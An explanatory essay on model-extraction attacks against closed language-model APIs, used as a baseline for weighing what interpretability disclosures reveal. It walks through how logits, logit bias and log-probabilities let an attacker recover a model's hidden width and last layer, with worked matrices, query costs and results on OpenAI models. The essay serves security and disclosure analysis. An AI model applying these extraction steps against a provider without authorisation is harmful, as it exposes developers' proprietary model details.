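# Model-stealing attacks through APIs as a baseline for judging what interpretability research leaks

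## What an API shows and what interpretability research shows

Most of the strongest language models are closed. The company that trained such a model keeps the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, on its own servers. It sells access through an API, an interface that lets customers send inputs to the model and receive its outputs. Customers can still learn things about the model that the company never announced. Model extraction, or model stealing, means learning a model's weights, structure or behaviour by querying it. Interpretability researchers instead study what a network computes between input and output, usually with access to the weights, and they publish much of what they find.

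APIs and interpretability research can both reveal facts about a closed model to its developer's competitors. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently worked out the size of production models' internal vectors from API outputs. Carlini's team also recovered the last layer of some of these models. So when a developer is deciding whether to publish an interpretability result or share it with another company, the question is how much more it would reveal than competitors can already learn by querying the model.

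### From prompt to next token

Suppose a customer sends the prompt "The capital of France is". The provider's software first splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and OpenAI's GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. The model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds information from earlier tokens and outputs a new vector of the same length for every token. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, change with each prompt, while the weights stay fixed.

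A model's width, or hidden dimension, is the length of the vector passed from layer to layer. In the LLaMA models it ranges from 4,096 to 8,192. Depth is the number of layers, and the parameter count is the total number of weights. According to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026), these numbers together determine a model's running cost, memory needs and capability, and providers commonly treat them as proprietary.

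To predict the next token, the model needs only the vector that the last layer produces at the last position, here the one for "is". Call this final internal vector $h$. The model multiplies it by the output projection matrix $W$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary and one column for every entry of $h$:

$$z = W h$$

The result $z$ contains one raw score, or logit, per token. A fixed formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

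$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Carlini and colleagues write the whole model as $f(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W \cdot g(x))$, where $x$ is the prompt, $W$ is the last matrix, and $g$ is everything the model computes before it. Nearly all the complexity is in $g$. The only steps after $g$ are multiplying by $W$ and applying the softmax, a standard formula.

Softmax destroys very little information about the logits. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the logarithms of these, the log-probabilities, are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Neighbouring log-probabilities differ by exactly 1, as the logits do. Adding 5 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the log-probabilities determine the logits of one prompt up to a shared constant. This is why a list of log-probabilities is useful to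 someone trying to learn about $W$.

Finally, the software samples one token according to the probabilities, most likely "Paris", appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token.

The customer sees the text of the response and can time how long it takes to arrive. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now add at most the log-probability of the token that the model produced. In early 2024, some APIs also returned log-probabilities for several of the top tokens and let the user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, an option called logit bias. Carlini and colleagues knew of no production API that returned the full vector of logits. Finlayson and colleagues suppose that providers withhold it because it is large and expensive to send, and perhaps also because it would help people copy the model. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large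 Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, assumes a more restricted interface that returns only text and hides the weights, logits, token probabilities, hidden states, gradients, architectural metadata, training data, hyperparameters and post-training procedures.

The smallest LLaMA model has about 7 billion parameters, a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its last layer, the output projection matrix $W$, therefore contains 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 131 million, which is roughly 2% of the model. A rival with a perfect copy of $W$ would still lack the other 98%, including every layer that processes the prompt.

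### What interpretability researchers hand over

Interpretability researchers work mostly in that other 98%. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the goal as knowing a network's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour or to accomplish other practical ends, such as controlling it. What comes out of the work takes several forms:

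- **Written findings** are prose, charts and examples that describe how a model does something.
- **Sparse-autoencoder features** are directions in the space of activations that often match a recognisable concept. Researchers find them by training a second network to rewrite activations as a sum of a few such directions.
- **Circuit diagrams** map which components of the network feed which others during a task. Researchers check them by swapping in activations from a different prompt and watching how the output changes.
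- **Probes** are small classifiers that detect a chosen concept in the activations.
- **Raw activations** are the internal numbers themselves, recorded over a set of prompts.
- **Explanation tools** answer each query with an account of what went on inside the model. Older ones mark which parts of the input mattered, and some newer ones return plain text.

Researchers can publish findings about a model without releasing the trained tools that produced them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. A description scores higher the more closely the rebuilt activation matches the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reported findings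 from applying the method to the company's closed Claude models. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, for example, the descriptions included the coming rhyme, "rabbit", before the model had reached it. Anthropic published findings like this for Claude, but the trained autoencoders it released are for several open models. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, announced a version that anyone can use on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals.

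The difference matters because a file of numbers can reveal a model's width and depth even when nobody meant to report them, while the sentence about the rabbit reveals neither. A sparse-autoencoder direction, a linear probe and a raw activation all have as many entries as the model is wide if they come from the vectors that pass between layers, so anyone who receives the file can find the width by counting, without an attack. Depth can leak in the same way. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens", made up of one linear map per layer, for reading out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. They released code and lenses, with a demonstration on an open Qwen model, whose architecture was already public. A complete set of such lenses for a closed model would disclose its depth to anyone who counted the maps.

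None of this is equivalent to releasing the model. Sharkey and colleagues stress that sparse autoencoders describe activations, which are the inputs and outputs of a network's mechanisms. They say that understanding the mechanisms themselves, which the weights implement, takes further analysis. The descriptions also lose information. In one experiment they cite, on the small open model GPT-2, replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions cut performance by 10% when the autoencoder had trained on data for the specific task, and by 40% when it had trained on the full range of text. Explanations in words are even less precise. Anthropic warns that its tool's explanations sometimes include details that were never in the text, and its researchers read them for recurring themes and then look for independent confirmation. A competitor who had the explanations without the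 activations would have fewer ways to confirm them.

Keeping a model's weights hidden does not by itself make an explanation tool safe to offer. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a review of 25 attacks that use explanations, distinguish what an attacker knows about a model from what the interface gives out. A service can keep every weight hidden and still return, with each answer, the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which measures how much the output would change if each input number changed slightly. They class such a service separately from a released artifact because its provider can limit queries or switch off the explanations, controls that have no effect once a file is public.

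What developers might share is also changing. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing models into components and towards safety work with effects in the near or medium term, including monitors that inspect activations directly. A developer who shared a working monitor for its own model would be sharing numbers, which is more like releasing a probe than publishing a research paper.

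### Accuracy and fidelity

How much a disclosure helps a rival also depends on what the rival wants from a copy. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separated two aims. Write $O(x)$ for the original model's top answer to input $x$, $\hat{O}(x)$ for the copy's answer, and $y$ for the correct one. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = y], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \Pr[\hat{O}(x) = O(x)].$$

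A copy of a model is accurate if it does the task well, and faithful if it does what the original does, mistakes included. These aims conflict whenever the original is imperfect. If the original answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, a perfectly faithful copy repeats the 10 errors and also scores 90, while a perfectly accurate copy scores 100 but matches the original on only 90 questions.

Jagielski and colleagues call the strictest form of fidelity functionally equivalent extraction, in which the copy and the original agree on every possible input. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" in this strict sense when they write about language models. Jagielski and colleagues proved that some networks of depth 2 and width $3k$ need on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values that one input can take. With 8-bit pixels ($p = 256$) and a width of 30, that is about $10^{24}$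 queries. The proof uses a worst case, in which the network returns zero almost everywhere and the attacker has to find the tiny region where it doesn't. Real models are not designed to be this hard to extract, but the theorem rules out a general method that can extract every network with few queries.

Even a functionally equivalent copy of a model may not have the developer's actual weights. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive constant and divide its outgoing weights by the same constant without changing any output. Nobody can tell from outputs alone which version the developer has. Raw activations come from the developer's version, so they can be used to determine details such as this scaling that no number of queries could. This doesn't help someone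 who only wants a model that behaves the same way, but it would matter to someone who wanted to apply the developer's probes or features to a reconstructed part of the model, because those fit only the original's coordinates.

Jagielski and colleagues also distinguish attackers by motive. Some steal a model to avoid the expense of building one. They usually care about accuracy, and the standard method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Others extract a model as reconnaissance, so they can rehearse attacks on the copy, for example by searching for inputs that fool it. They need fidelity, because what works on the copy has to work on the original.

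### What developers withhold, and why

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) disclosed that GPT-4 was a transformer, trained on public and licensed data among other material and then fine-tuned with human feedback. Citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", OpenAI gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method. It planned to share further details with outside parties who could advise on how to weigh those two considerations against the scientific value of transparency. Google's report on PaLM 2 also withheld the model's size and architecture.

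The competitive reason is mainly financial. Jagielski and colleagues pointed out that the search for a good architecture, training algorithm and settings often costs more than the final training run, so a rival who learns the result saves the larger sum. Developers still almost never reveal parameter counts in 2026, and Nikolić offers a further motive for hiding them. The count determines the computing power and memory needed to serve a model, so an outsider who knew it could check the provider's costs. On safety, Carlini and colleagues read OpenAI's phrase as the familiar point that a model is easier to attack when the attacker knows more about it.

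The width and the last layer in the formula $z = Wh$ are facts about architecture, but much of OpenAI's list, including dataset construction and training method, leaves no such direct trace in the logits. Interpretability work sometimes does involve these details. Anthropic mentions that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and that natural language autoencoders helped its researchers find the training data responsible. Competitors would learn something about how the company builds its datasets from a detailed write-up of such a case, though more from the account of what happened than from the activations.

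Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning a model's last layer. They thought the result mattered chiefly because nobody had extracted precise information about a deployed transformer before. In a companion post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they recalled that most people, themselves included, had dismissed extraction as impractical because stealing or distilling a model would generally cost at least as much as training one. At the end of the paper, they leave open how hazardous such attacks are in practice and whether recovering weights threatens developers more than the copying already possible through black-box access, meaning the ability to send inputs and read outputs.

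## How to measure what a disclosure adds

The question that Carlini and colleagues left open calls for a subtraction, and Oksuz and colleagues wrote one down for attacks that use explanations. They compare an attacker who has the explanation with the same attacker without it, and call the difference marginal leakage:

$$\Delta_{\text{XAI}} = M(A \mid o, e, K, Q) - M(A \mid o, K, Q)$$

XAI stands for "explainable AI". $M$ is a score for how well the attack works, such as the fidelity of the copy, and $A$ is the attacker, including the method it uses. The vertical bar means "given". The attacker has the model's ordinary output $o$, the explanation $e$, some prior knowledge $K$ and a budget of $Q$ queries. The second term is the same but without $e$. If $M$ measures error, a lower score means a better attack, so the sign flips. For interpretability research, $e$ can be anything a developer might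 share, from a chart in a paper to a file of activations.

### Changing only the explanation

If anything besides $e$ differs between the two terms, the result also includes the effect of that difference. Suppose an old attack produced a copy with 60% fidelity, and a new attack that uses explanations reaches 80%. But the new attack also trains its copy in a better way, and with that training and no explanations it reaches 77%. The explanations therefore added 3 of the 20 points, and the better training added 17.

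Oksuz and colleagues found that many studies changed the optimizer, the query strategy or the architecture along with the explanations. They cite an attack by Liu and colleagues that detects whether a record was in a model's training data. The attack did well with explanations, but a version without them also did substantially better than older attacks. The attacker without the disclosure has to be competent, because almost any disclosure looks dangerous when compared with a weak attack.

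To show what a study held fixed, Oksuz and colleagues describe an attack setting by six items:

$$\mathcal{T} = \langle G, K_M, O, A_E, K_D, Q \rangle$$

Suppose a company wants to copy a closed model's coding ability, and the model's developer has published a file of features. The six items might then be:

- $G$, the attacker's goal and the asset at risk: to match the model's answers on coding problems.
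- $K_M$, what the attacker knows about the model: that it is a transformer, but not its width or depth.
- $O$, the output that the service returns: text, and the log-probability of each token in it.
- $A_E$, how the attacker gets the explanation: by downloading the file.
- $K_D$, other data and knowledge: public code and a few open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.
- $Q$, the query budget, and whether the attacker can adapt its queries as it goes: 10 million queries, with each batch chosen after seeing the last.

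To measure what the file adds, one changes $A_E$ from "download" to "none" and keeps the other five fixed. The $K$ in the formula corresponds to $K_M$ and $K_D$ together.

A developer that shares several things also has to test them together. A probe is little use to a rival who has no activations to run it on, and a file of unlabelled activations is hard to interpret. Each could score near zero alone, but a rival with both could find which prompts made the model represent the probe's concept.

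### How an explanation reaches an attacker

Oksuz and colleagues found five routes in the attacks they reviewed:

- The service returns an explanation along with its answer to the attacker's query (target-released).
- The attacker works out an explanation from ordinary outputs, for instance by training a stand-in model and explaining that (attacker-derived). Switching off the explanation service doesn't prevent this.
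- The service explains an answer to one customer, and someone else gets hold of the report because the customer shared it or a thief stole it (secondary disclosure).
- The attacker uses quantities that normally only the developer's staff see, during training or debugging (privileged access).
- The developer publishes an explanation of the whole model, such as a simpler model that approximates it (released global artifact).

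A published paper or a downloadable feature set fits best under the last of these. If a developer instead gives activations to another company in confidence, that company has privileged access. If it then leaks them, whoever receives them benefits from secondary disclosure.

Very little of the evidence concerns released artifacts. All 13 model-extraction studies in the review assume a live service that returns explanations, though one also tried explanations that the attacker derived. The only study of a released artifact tested whether attackers could identify training records, which is a different problem from copying the model. Experiments on explanation services are therefore only indirect evidence about what a paper leaks.

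An artifact's $e$ stays the same size however many queries a rival makes to the model, while an explanation service's $e$ grows with every query. A file of 16,000 feature directions with 4,096 entries each contains about 66 million numbers. A service that returned one vector of 4,096 numbers per query would match the file's size after 16,000 queries, and the rival could choose each query based on the earlier answers. Counting numbers is a crude measure, because a rival may have no use for most of them, but it shows why a service can't have a single figure for marginal leakage. Oksuz and colleagues recommend plotting the copy's fidelity against the number of queries. Two such curves, one with explanations and one without, would show the marginal leakage at each number of queries.

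A public artifact complicates the measurement because it becomes part of $K$ for every later attack, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Fidelity, queries, money and time

Oksuz and colleagues allow several choices of $M$. For extraction, it can be the fidelity gained at a fixed number of queries or the number of queries saved at a fixed fidelity. The same disclosure can look very different under these two measures.

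Suppose a developer releases a feature file for a closed model while a rival is training a copy on that model's answers. The numbers below are invented.

| Queries | Fidelity without the file | Fidelity with the file | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 70% | 82% | 12 points |
| 200,000 | 81% | 90% | 9 points |
| 1,000,000 | 90% | 90.5% | 0.5 points |

At a million queries, the file adds only half a percentage point of fidelity. But a rival who only wants 90% fidelity can now stop at 200,000 queries instead of a million. If a thousand queries cost $1, that saves $800, which is negligible for an AI company. If the provider limits each customer to 10,000 queries a day, it also saves 80 days, which might matter a lot.

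I would not pick one of these as the true measure of leakage.

A disclosure's savings are best measured in whatever the rival is short of. A startup may be short of money, while a large competitor is more likely to run into rate limits or the provider's abuse detection. Oksuz and colleagues point out that detecting high query volumes becomes a weaker defence as attacks need fewer queries, so a disclosure that saves a rival very little money can still help it go unnoticed.

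Carlini and colleagues measured an attack's price and duration separately. Their "token cost" counts the tokens sent and received, which determine the bill, and their "query cost" represents how long the attack takes under a provider's limits. Finding the width of each of two GPT-3.5 versions took fewer than 40 million queries, but one cost $200 and the other $800.

Even query counts are hard to compare, because queries differ in how much computation they require and how much information they return. A single request for an explanation may make the server run the model many times, and a gradient can contain thousands of numbers. Oksuz and colleagues want studies to report the number of requests, the size and precision of each response and, where possible, the computation used to produce it.

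Percentages can mislead as well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Likewise, a disclosure that halves the cost of an attack saves a rival $1 if the attack cost $2, but $1 million if it cost $2 million.

Some secrets have no price in queries at all. The last layer has the same kind of ambiguity as the scaling of ReLU units, since one can replace $W$ with $WG$ and $h$ with $G^{-1}h$, where $G$ is any invertible matrix, and get the same logits:

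$$(WG)(G^{-1}h) = Wh$$

Carlini and colleagues proved that, for the usual transformer design, even full logits are not enough to identify the developer's actual $W$. If the developer released the final internal vectors for enough prompts, a rival who had also recovered the logits for those prompts could solve for $W$ directly. That leak is infinite when measured by the money it saves the rival, because no number of queries would reveal $W$. Yet it may add nothing to fidelity, since the rival's version of the layer already gave the same outputs. For secrets like this, naming the secret and saying what a rival could do with it is more informative than giving a number.

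### Choosing the baseline

The second term of the formula depends on what the rival could do without the disclosure. At least four baselines are possible: permissive APIs like those of early 2024, today's more restricted APIs, distillation, and the study of open-weight models.

Suppose a developer wants to publish a probe that reveals a closed model's width. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096 through an early-2024 API for less than $1,000, so the probe would save an attacker less than that. Under restrictions like today's, Ellis and colleagues typically needed about 400 billion tokens per model to get within 30% of the true width, and they tested open models no wider than 4,096. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost $400,000, while the probe gives the exact width for free. The probe therefore leaks a negligible amount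 relative to the early-2024 API, but a substantial amount relative to an API with the newer restrictions.

Disclosing a model's width adds little for a rival who only wants the model's abilities, because the rival can use distillation to train a copy of any width on the model's answers.

Open-weight models matter a great deal when judging what a general finding leaks, though they can't reveal a closed model's width. For example, it would be hard to establish through queries alone that a model chooses a rhyme before it writes the line, so this finding looks like a real leak compared with any API baseline. But a rival with its own interpretability team could look for the same behaviour in an open-weight model. If the team found it there, publication would have told the rival almost nothing about how language models work.

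The early-2024 baseline applies only to models that providers served through such an API before the restrictions. Rivals could have learned the widths of those models, but may not have. Carlini's team deleted the data from its attack and, at OpenAI's request, did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models. Finlayson and colleagues published their estimate for gpt-3.5-turbo, so anyone could then get it without paying to run an attack.

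### What rivals would have learned anyway

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) asks when publishing AI research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. The difference between what attackers could learn and what they would learn is central to its account. The paper uses the term "counterfactual possession" for cases in which an attacker would acquire the knowledge even if the research were not published, whether by discovering it independently, getting it from other attackers, or reading it in someone else's publication. The more likely this is, the less difference publication makes.

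One of their examples is GPT-2, a language model whose larger versions OpenAI held back in 2019 over concerns about misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same. Their success in building it was evidence that others could discover the knowledge independently, but publishing it meant that others no longer had to.

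Carlini and colleagues defended publishing their attack by arguing that malicious actors would probably find the vulnerability too, since Finlayson's team had found it independently. Independent discovery is good evidence of this when anyone with API access could find the attack. The argument doesn't apply to findings that depend on a closed model's weights, because a rival without the weights can't repeat the work on that model.

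Attackers also have to be able to use what they read. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps most in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people can apply the knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. Where the zone lies depends on what the researchers release. A strong insight helps capable groups that had narrowly missed it, code helps less capable ones, and trained weights help those who can't afford the training. They also warn against considering only the most capable actors. A developer worried about competitors would therefore calculate marginal leakage separately for different rivals, since a leading laboratory may already know a technique that would save a smaller company months of work.

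*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) applied the same kind of comparison to open-weight models. It found too little research to say how much these models add to risks like cyberattacks and bioweapons beyond what existing technology allows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines.

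Researchers sometimes say that another group will soon publish the same result, or that their paper adds little to the existing literature. Shevlane and Dafoe think these two arguments about what attackers would have learned anyway should play no part in deciding whether to publish. They want researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" The marginal-leakage formula, however, subtracts published knowledge, because it is part of $K$. Shevlane and Dafoe could therefore advise against a disclosure that has almost no marginal leakage.

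Their rule makes more sense when there are many disclosures in a row. Suppose that each of ten disclosures cuts a rival's cost of copying a model by 10%, another invented number. Each cut looks minor compared with the cost just before it, but together they reduce the cost to $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, of its original level. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same problem with the risks of AI models. If the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can seem safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) call this a "boiling frog" effect in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*.

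If ten disclosures each cut a rival's remaining costs by 10%, together they cut the original costs by about 65%. A developer can avoid missing this total by also measuring each disclosure against a baseline with a fixed date, such as what rivals could learn before the first disclosure. The tenth disclosure would then count as part of a 65% reduction rather than as a 10% reduction on its own.

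## Recovering a model's width and last layer from its outputs

In March 2024, Carlini and colleagues and Finlayson and colleagues independently published the same consequence of the formula $z = Wh$. A language model's vocabulary may contain 100,000 tokens, but the model computes all their scores from a final internal vector with only a few thousand entries, so the scores can't vary independently. Anyone who collects enough of these scores can work out the number of entries in the vector, which is the model's width.

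### A model with four tokens

Imagine a model with a vocabulary of four tokens and a width of two, whose last layer is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose that three prompts lead to the final internal vectors $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,2)$. Multiplying each by $W$ gives three lists of logits:

$$z_1 = (1, 0, 1, 2), \qquad z_2 = (0, 1, 1, -1), \qquad z_3 = (1, 2, 3, 0)$$

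The third list equals the first plus twice the second, because $(1,2)$ is $(1,0)$ plus twice $(0,1)$ and multiplying by $W$ preserves such sums. A customer can check this from the logits without knowing $W$. Any other prompt, with internal vector $(a, b)$, has logits $a z_1 + b z_2$. Two lists are therefore enough to build every output this model can produce, so its width is two.

For a real model, write $d$ for the width. Put the logits of $n$ prompts side by side as the columns of a matrix $Q$, and the corresponding internal vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$. Then $Q = WH$. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that one can pick without any of them being a combination of the others. Carlini and colleagues proved that

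$$\text{rank}(Q) \le d,$$

with equality if $W$ and $H$ both have rank $d$. For $H$ to have rank $d$, the attacker needs at least $d$ prompts, and their internal vectors must between them use every available direction.

APIs return log-probabilities rather than logits, which differ from them by a constant that changes from prompt to prompt. Finlayson and colleagues remove the constant by subtracting each list's average from its entries. In the example, the lists become $(0, -1, 0, 1)$, $(-0.25, 0.75, 0.75, -1.25)$ and $(-0.5, 0.5, 1.5, -1.5)$, and the third still equals the first plus twice the second.

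Rounding can raise the rank. If the API reported the 3 in $z_3$ as 3.01, no list would be an exact combination of the other two, and the rank would be three. Both teams therefore look at singular values, which measure how far the columns of a matrix spread out along a series of perpendicular directions, from the largest spread to the smallest. A direction in which the columns don't spread at all has a singular value of zero. The exact logits above have singular values of about 4.12, 2.45 and 0, and with the rounding error these become about 4.13, 2.45 and 0.002. The second is about a thousand times the third, while the first is less than twice the second. Carlini and colleagues take the width to be the number of singular values before the largest such drop, which is two here.

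They illustrate this with Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. With fewer than 2,048 prompts, the singular values show no drop, because the rank can't exceed the number of prompts. Beyond that point, additional prompts add only tiny singular values. The attacker doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary, since the logits of slightly more than $d$ tokens have the same rank. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this cuts the number of logits to collect by a factor of about 24.

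### The last layer in unknown coordinates

The singular value decomposition of $Q$ also gives $d$ directions that span the column space of $Q$. The columns of $W$ span the same space, so an attacker can recover the last layer as $WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible $d \times d$ matrix.

In the four-token model, take

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WG = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

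For the third prompt, $G^{-1}$ turns the internal vector $(1,2)$ into $(-1,2)$. Multiplying $WG$ by $(-1,2)$ gives $(1,2,3,0)$, the same logits as before.

The earlier layers don't reveal which version is the developer's, because their weights are also unknown and a different set of weights could produce the transformed vector in place of $h$. Carlini and colleagues show how to construct such weights for the usual transformer designs. Most transformers also normalise the vector's length before the last layer, which rules out many choices of $G$ and leaves only rotations and reflections, since these don't change lengths. Outputs could therefore in principle determine $W$ up to a rotation or reflection, but the team has an efficient algorithm only for the weaker result, with an arbitrary $G$.

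At a width of 4,096, $G$ contains about 16.8 million unknown numbers, compared with 131 million in the last layer of the smallest LLaMA model. Narrowing $G$ to a rotation or reflection would roughly halve the unknowns. Carlini and colleagues note that providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, so probably only one choice of $G$ would make all the recovered weights fit the few values allowed. Finding that choice is computationally intractable in general, though perhaps not in every case. Finlayson and colleagues suggest assuming that the rows of $W$ all have about the same length, which would leave only a rotation unknown. Disclosed activations would remove the ambiguity more directly.

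For some purposes, $WG$ is as useful to an attacker as $W$. With $WG$ and the logits for a prompt, the attacker can solve for $G^{-1}h$, which is the model's final internal vector in different coordinates. A linear probe trained on these vectors could detect the same concepts as one trained on the originals, because the probe's weights can compensate for $G$. So a developer who published a probe for the final vector would save a rival the work of training it, but would reveal only the kind of information that the rival could already get through a permissive API.

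The logits can also help an attacker infer which type of normalisation a model uses. LayerNorm, a common type, subtracts the average of a vector's entries and usually adds a fixed vector afterwards, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction. If an attacker subtracts the average output over all prompts, the fixed vector cancels, and the rank of the outputs falls by one for a LayerNorm model but stays the same for an RMSNorm model. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on open models and then saw the drop in two closed OpenAI models, ada and babbage.

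Finlayson and colleagues were more interested in the space of possible outputs, which they call the model's image. They found that it can be used to identify the model. An output from one training checkpoint of the small open model Pythia 70M fitted that checkpoint's image, but not those of the checkpoints just before and after it. Customers could use this to notice when a provider replaces a model without announcing it. If the logits change but the image doesn't, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only the earlier layers. Competitors could track a provider's updates in the same way.

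### Rebuilding logits from a few log-probabilities

No production API returned all the logits that these calculations need. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the top five tokens and let customers add a bias of between −100 and 100 to the logits of up to 300 tokens. An attacker could combine these two features to recover the missing logits.

The third prompt has logits $(1,2,3,0)$, so an API that shows only the top two tokens would normally show tokens 3 and 2. If the customer adds 10 to the logit of token 4, the API shows tokens 4 and 3 instead. Their log-probabilities differ by 7, as their logits do, because softmax subtracts the same constant from both. Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −3, so the original logit of token 4 is 3 below that of token 3. Repeating this with the other tokens gives every logit relative to token 3, which is enough for the rank calculation.

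With five visible tokens, one serves as the reference, so each query reveals four new logits. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens then takes 25,000 queries per prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries by making the model emit the same token repeatedly, so that one query revealed logits at several positions in the text.

Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's API sometimes gave slightly different answers to an identical query, possibly because several copies of the model were running on different hardware. They used a second unbiased token to work out which version had answered. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo with four versions, they estimated that this would raise the number of calls per full output from 25,000 to about 133,000, and the price of the whole image from $512 to $2,724. Once someone has the image, each new full output takes only about 800 calls, because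 the logits of about $d$ tokens determine the rest. One person could pay for the image and share it with everyone.

Removing log-probabilities makes the attack slower without preventing it. An attacker can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, and the bias needed equals the gap between its logit and the top one. Carlini and colleagues compared the methods on accuracy and on queries per logit:

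| What the API offers | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|
| Top five log-probabilities and logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top log-probability and a bias of 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 |
| Logit bias only, simple search | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Logit bias only, best method | 3.7 | 18.0 |

Without log-probabilities, even the best method needs about 15 times as many queries as the attack with both features, and is less precise. Finlayson and colleagues assumed a simpler search, so they estimated a larger increase in the cost of recovering the image, from $410 to $16,384. They knew of no way to recover full outputs if a provider removed logit bias altogether. They still argued against removing these features, partly because customers use logit bias to block unwanted tokens and partly because they thought the benefits of auditing outweighed the harm to providers. OpenAI and Google changed their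 APIs after Carlini's team told them about the attack.

A provider could also mislead attackers about the width. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, look 1,024 wide by adding extra columns to its last layer and feeding them random noise. The noise was too weak to change the model's predictions much, but strong enough to look like genuine dimensions. Anyone who infers a width from an API therefore has to assume that the provider hasn't done this.

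### Results on open and closed models

Carlini and colleagues first tested the method on six open models whose widths and weights they could check:

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
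| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

The error is the root-mean-square difference between the recovered and true weights. A randomly initialised layer would have an error of about 0.02, which is 30 to 700 times worse. The researchers calculated these errors after choosing the $G$ that best matched the recovered layer to the real one, which an outsider can't do without the real weights. The attack therefore finds the right space very precisely, but the attacker still can't tell which $G$ is correct.

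GPT-2 Small is the only model whose width the attack clearly got wrong. The team ran the model on 10,000 prompts and examined its final internal vectors directly. At the model's default precision, these vectors spanned only 757 dimensions. In 64-bit arithmetic all 768 appeared, but the last dozen or so were much weaker than the others. The attack had correctly measured how many dimensions the model was using, which was fewer than its full width of 768.

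With OpenAI's permission, the team then attacked five of its production models, as they stood on 1 January 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Error in the last layer | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | 0.0005 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | 0.0007 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | not attempted | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | not attempted | $2,000 (estimate) |
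| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | not attempted | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. The researchers published the first three because OpenAI had since retired those models. To protect the weights, they did not extract the last layer of the three newer models.

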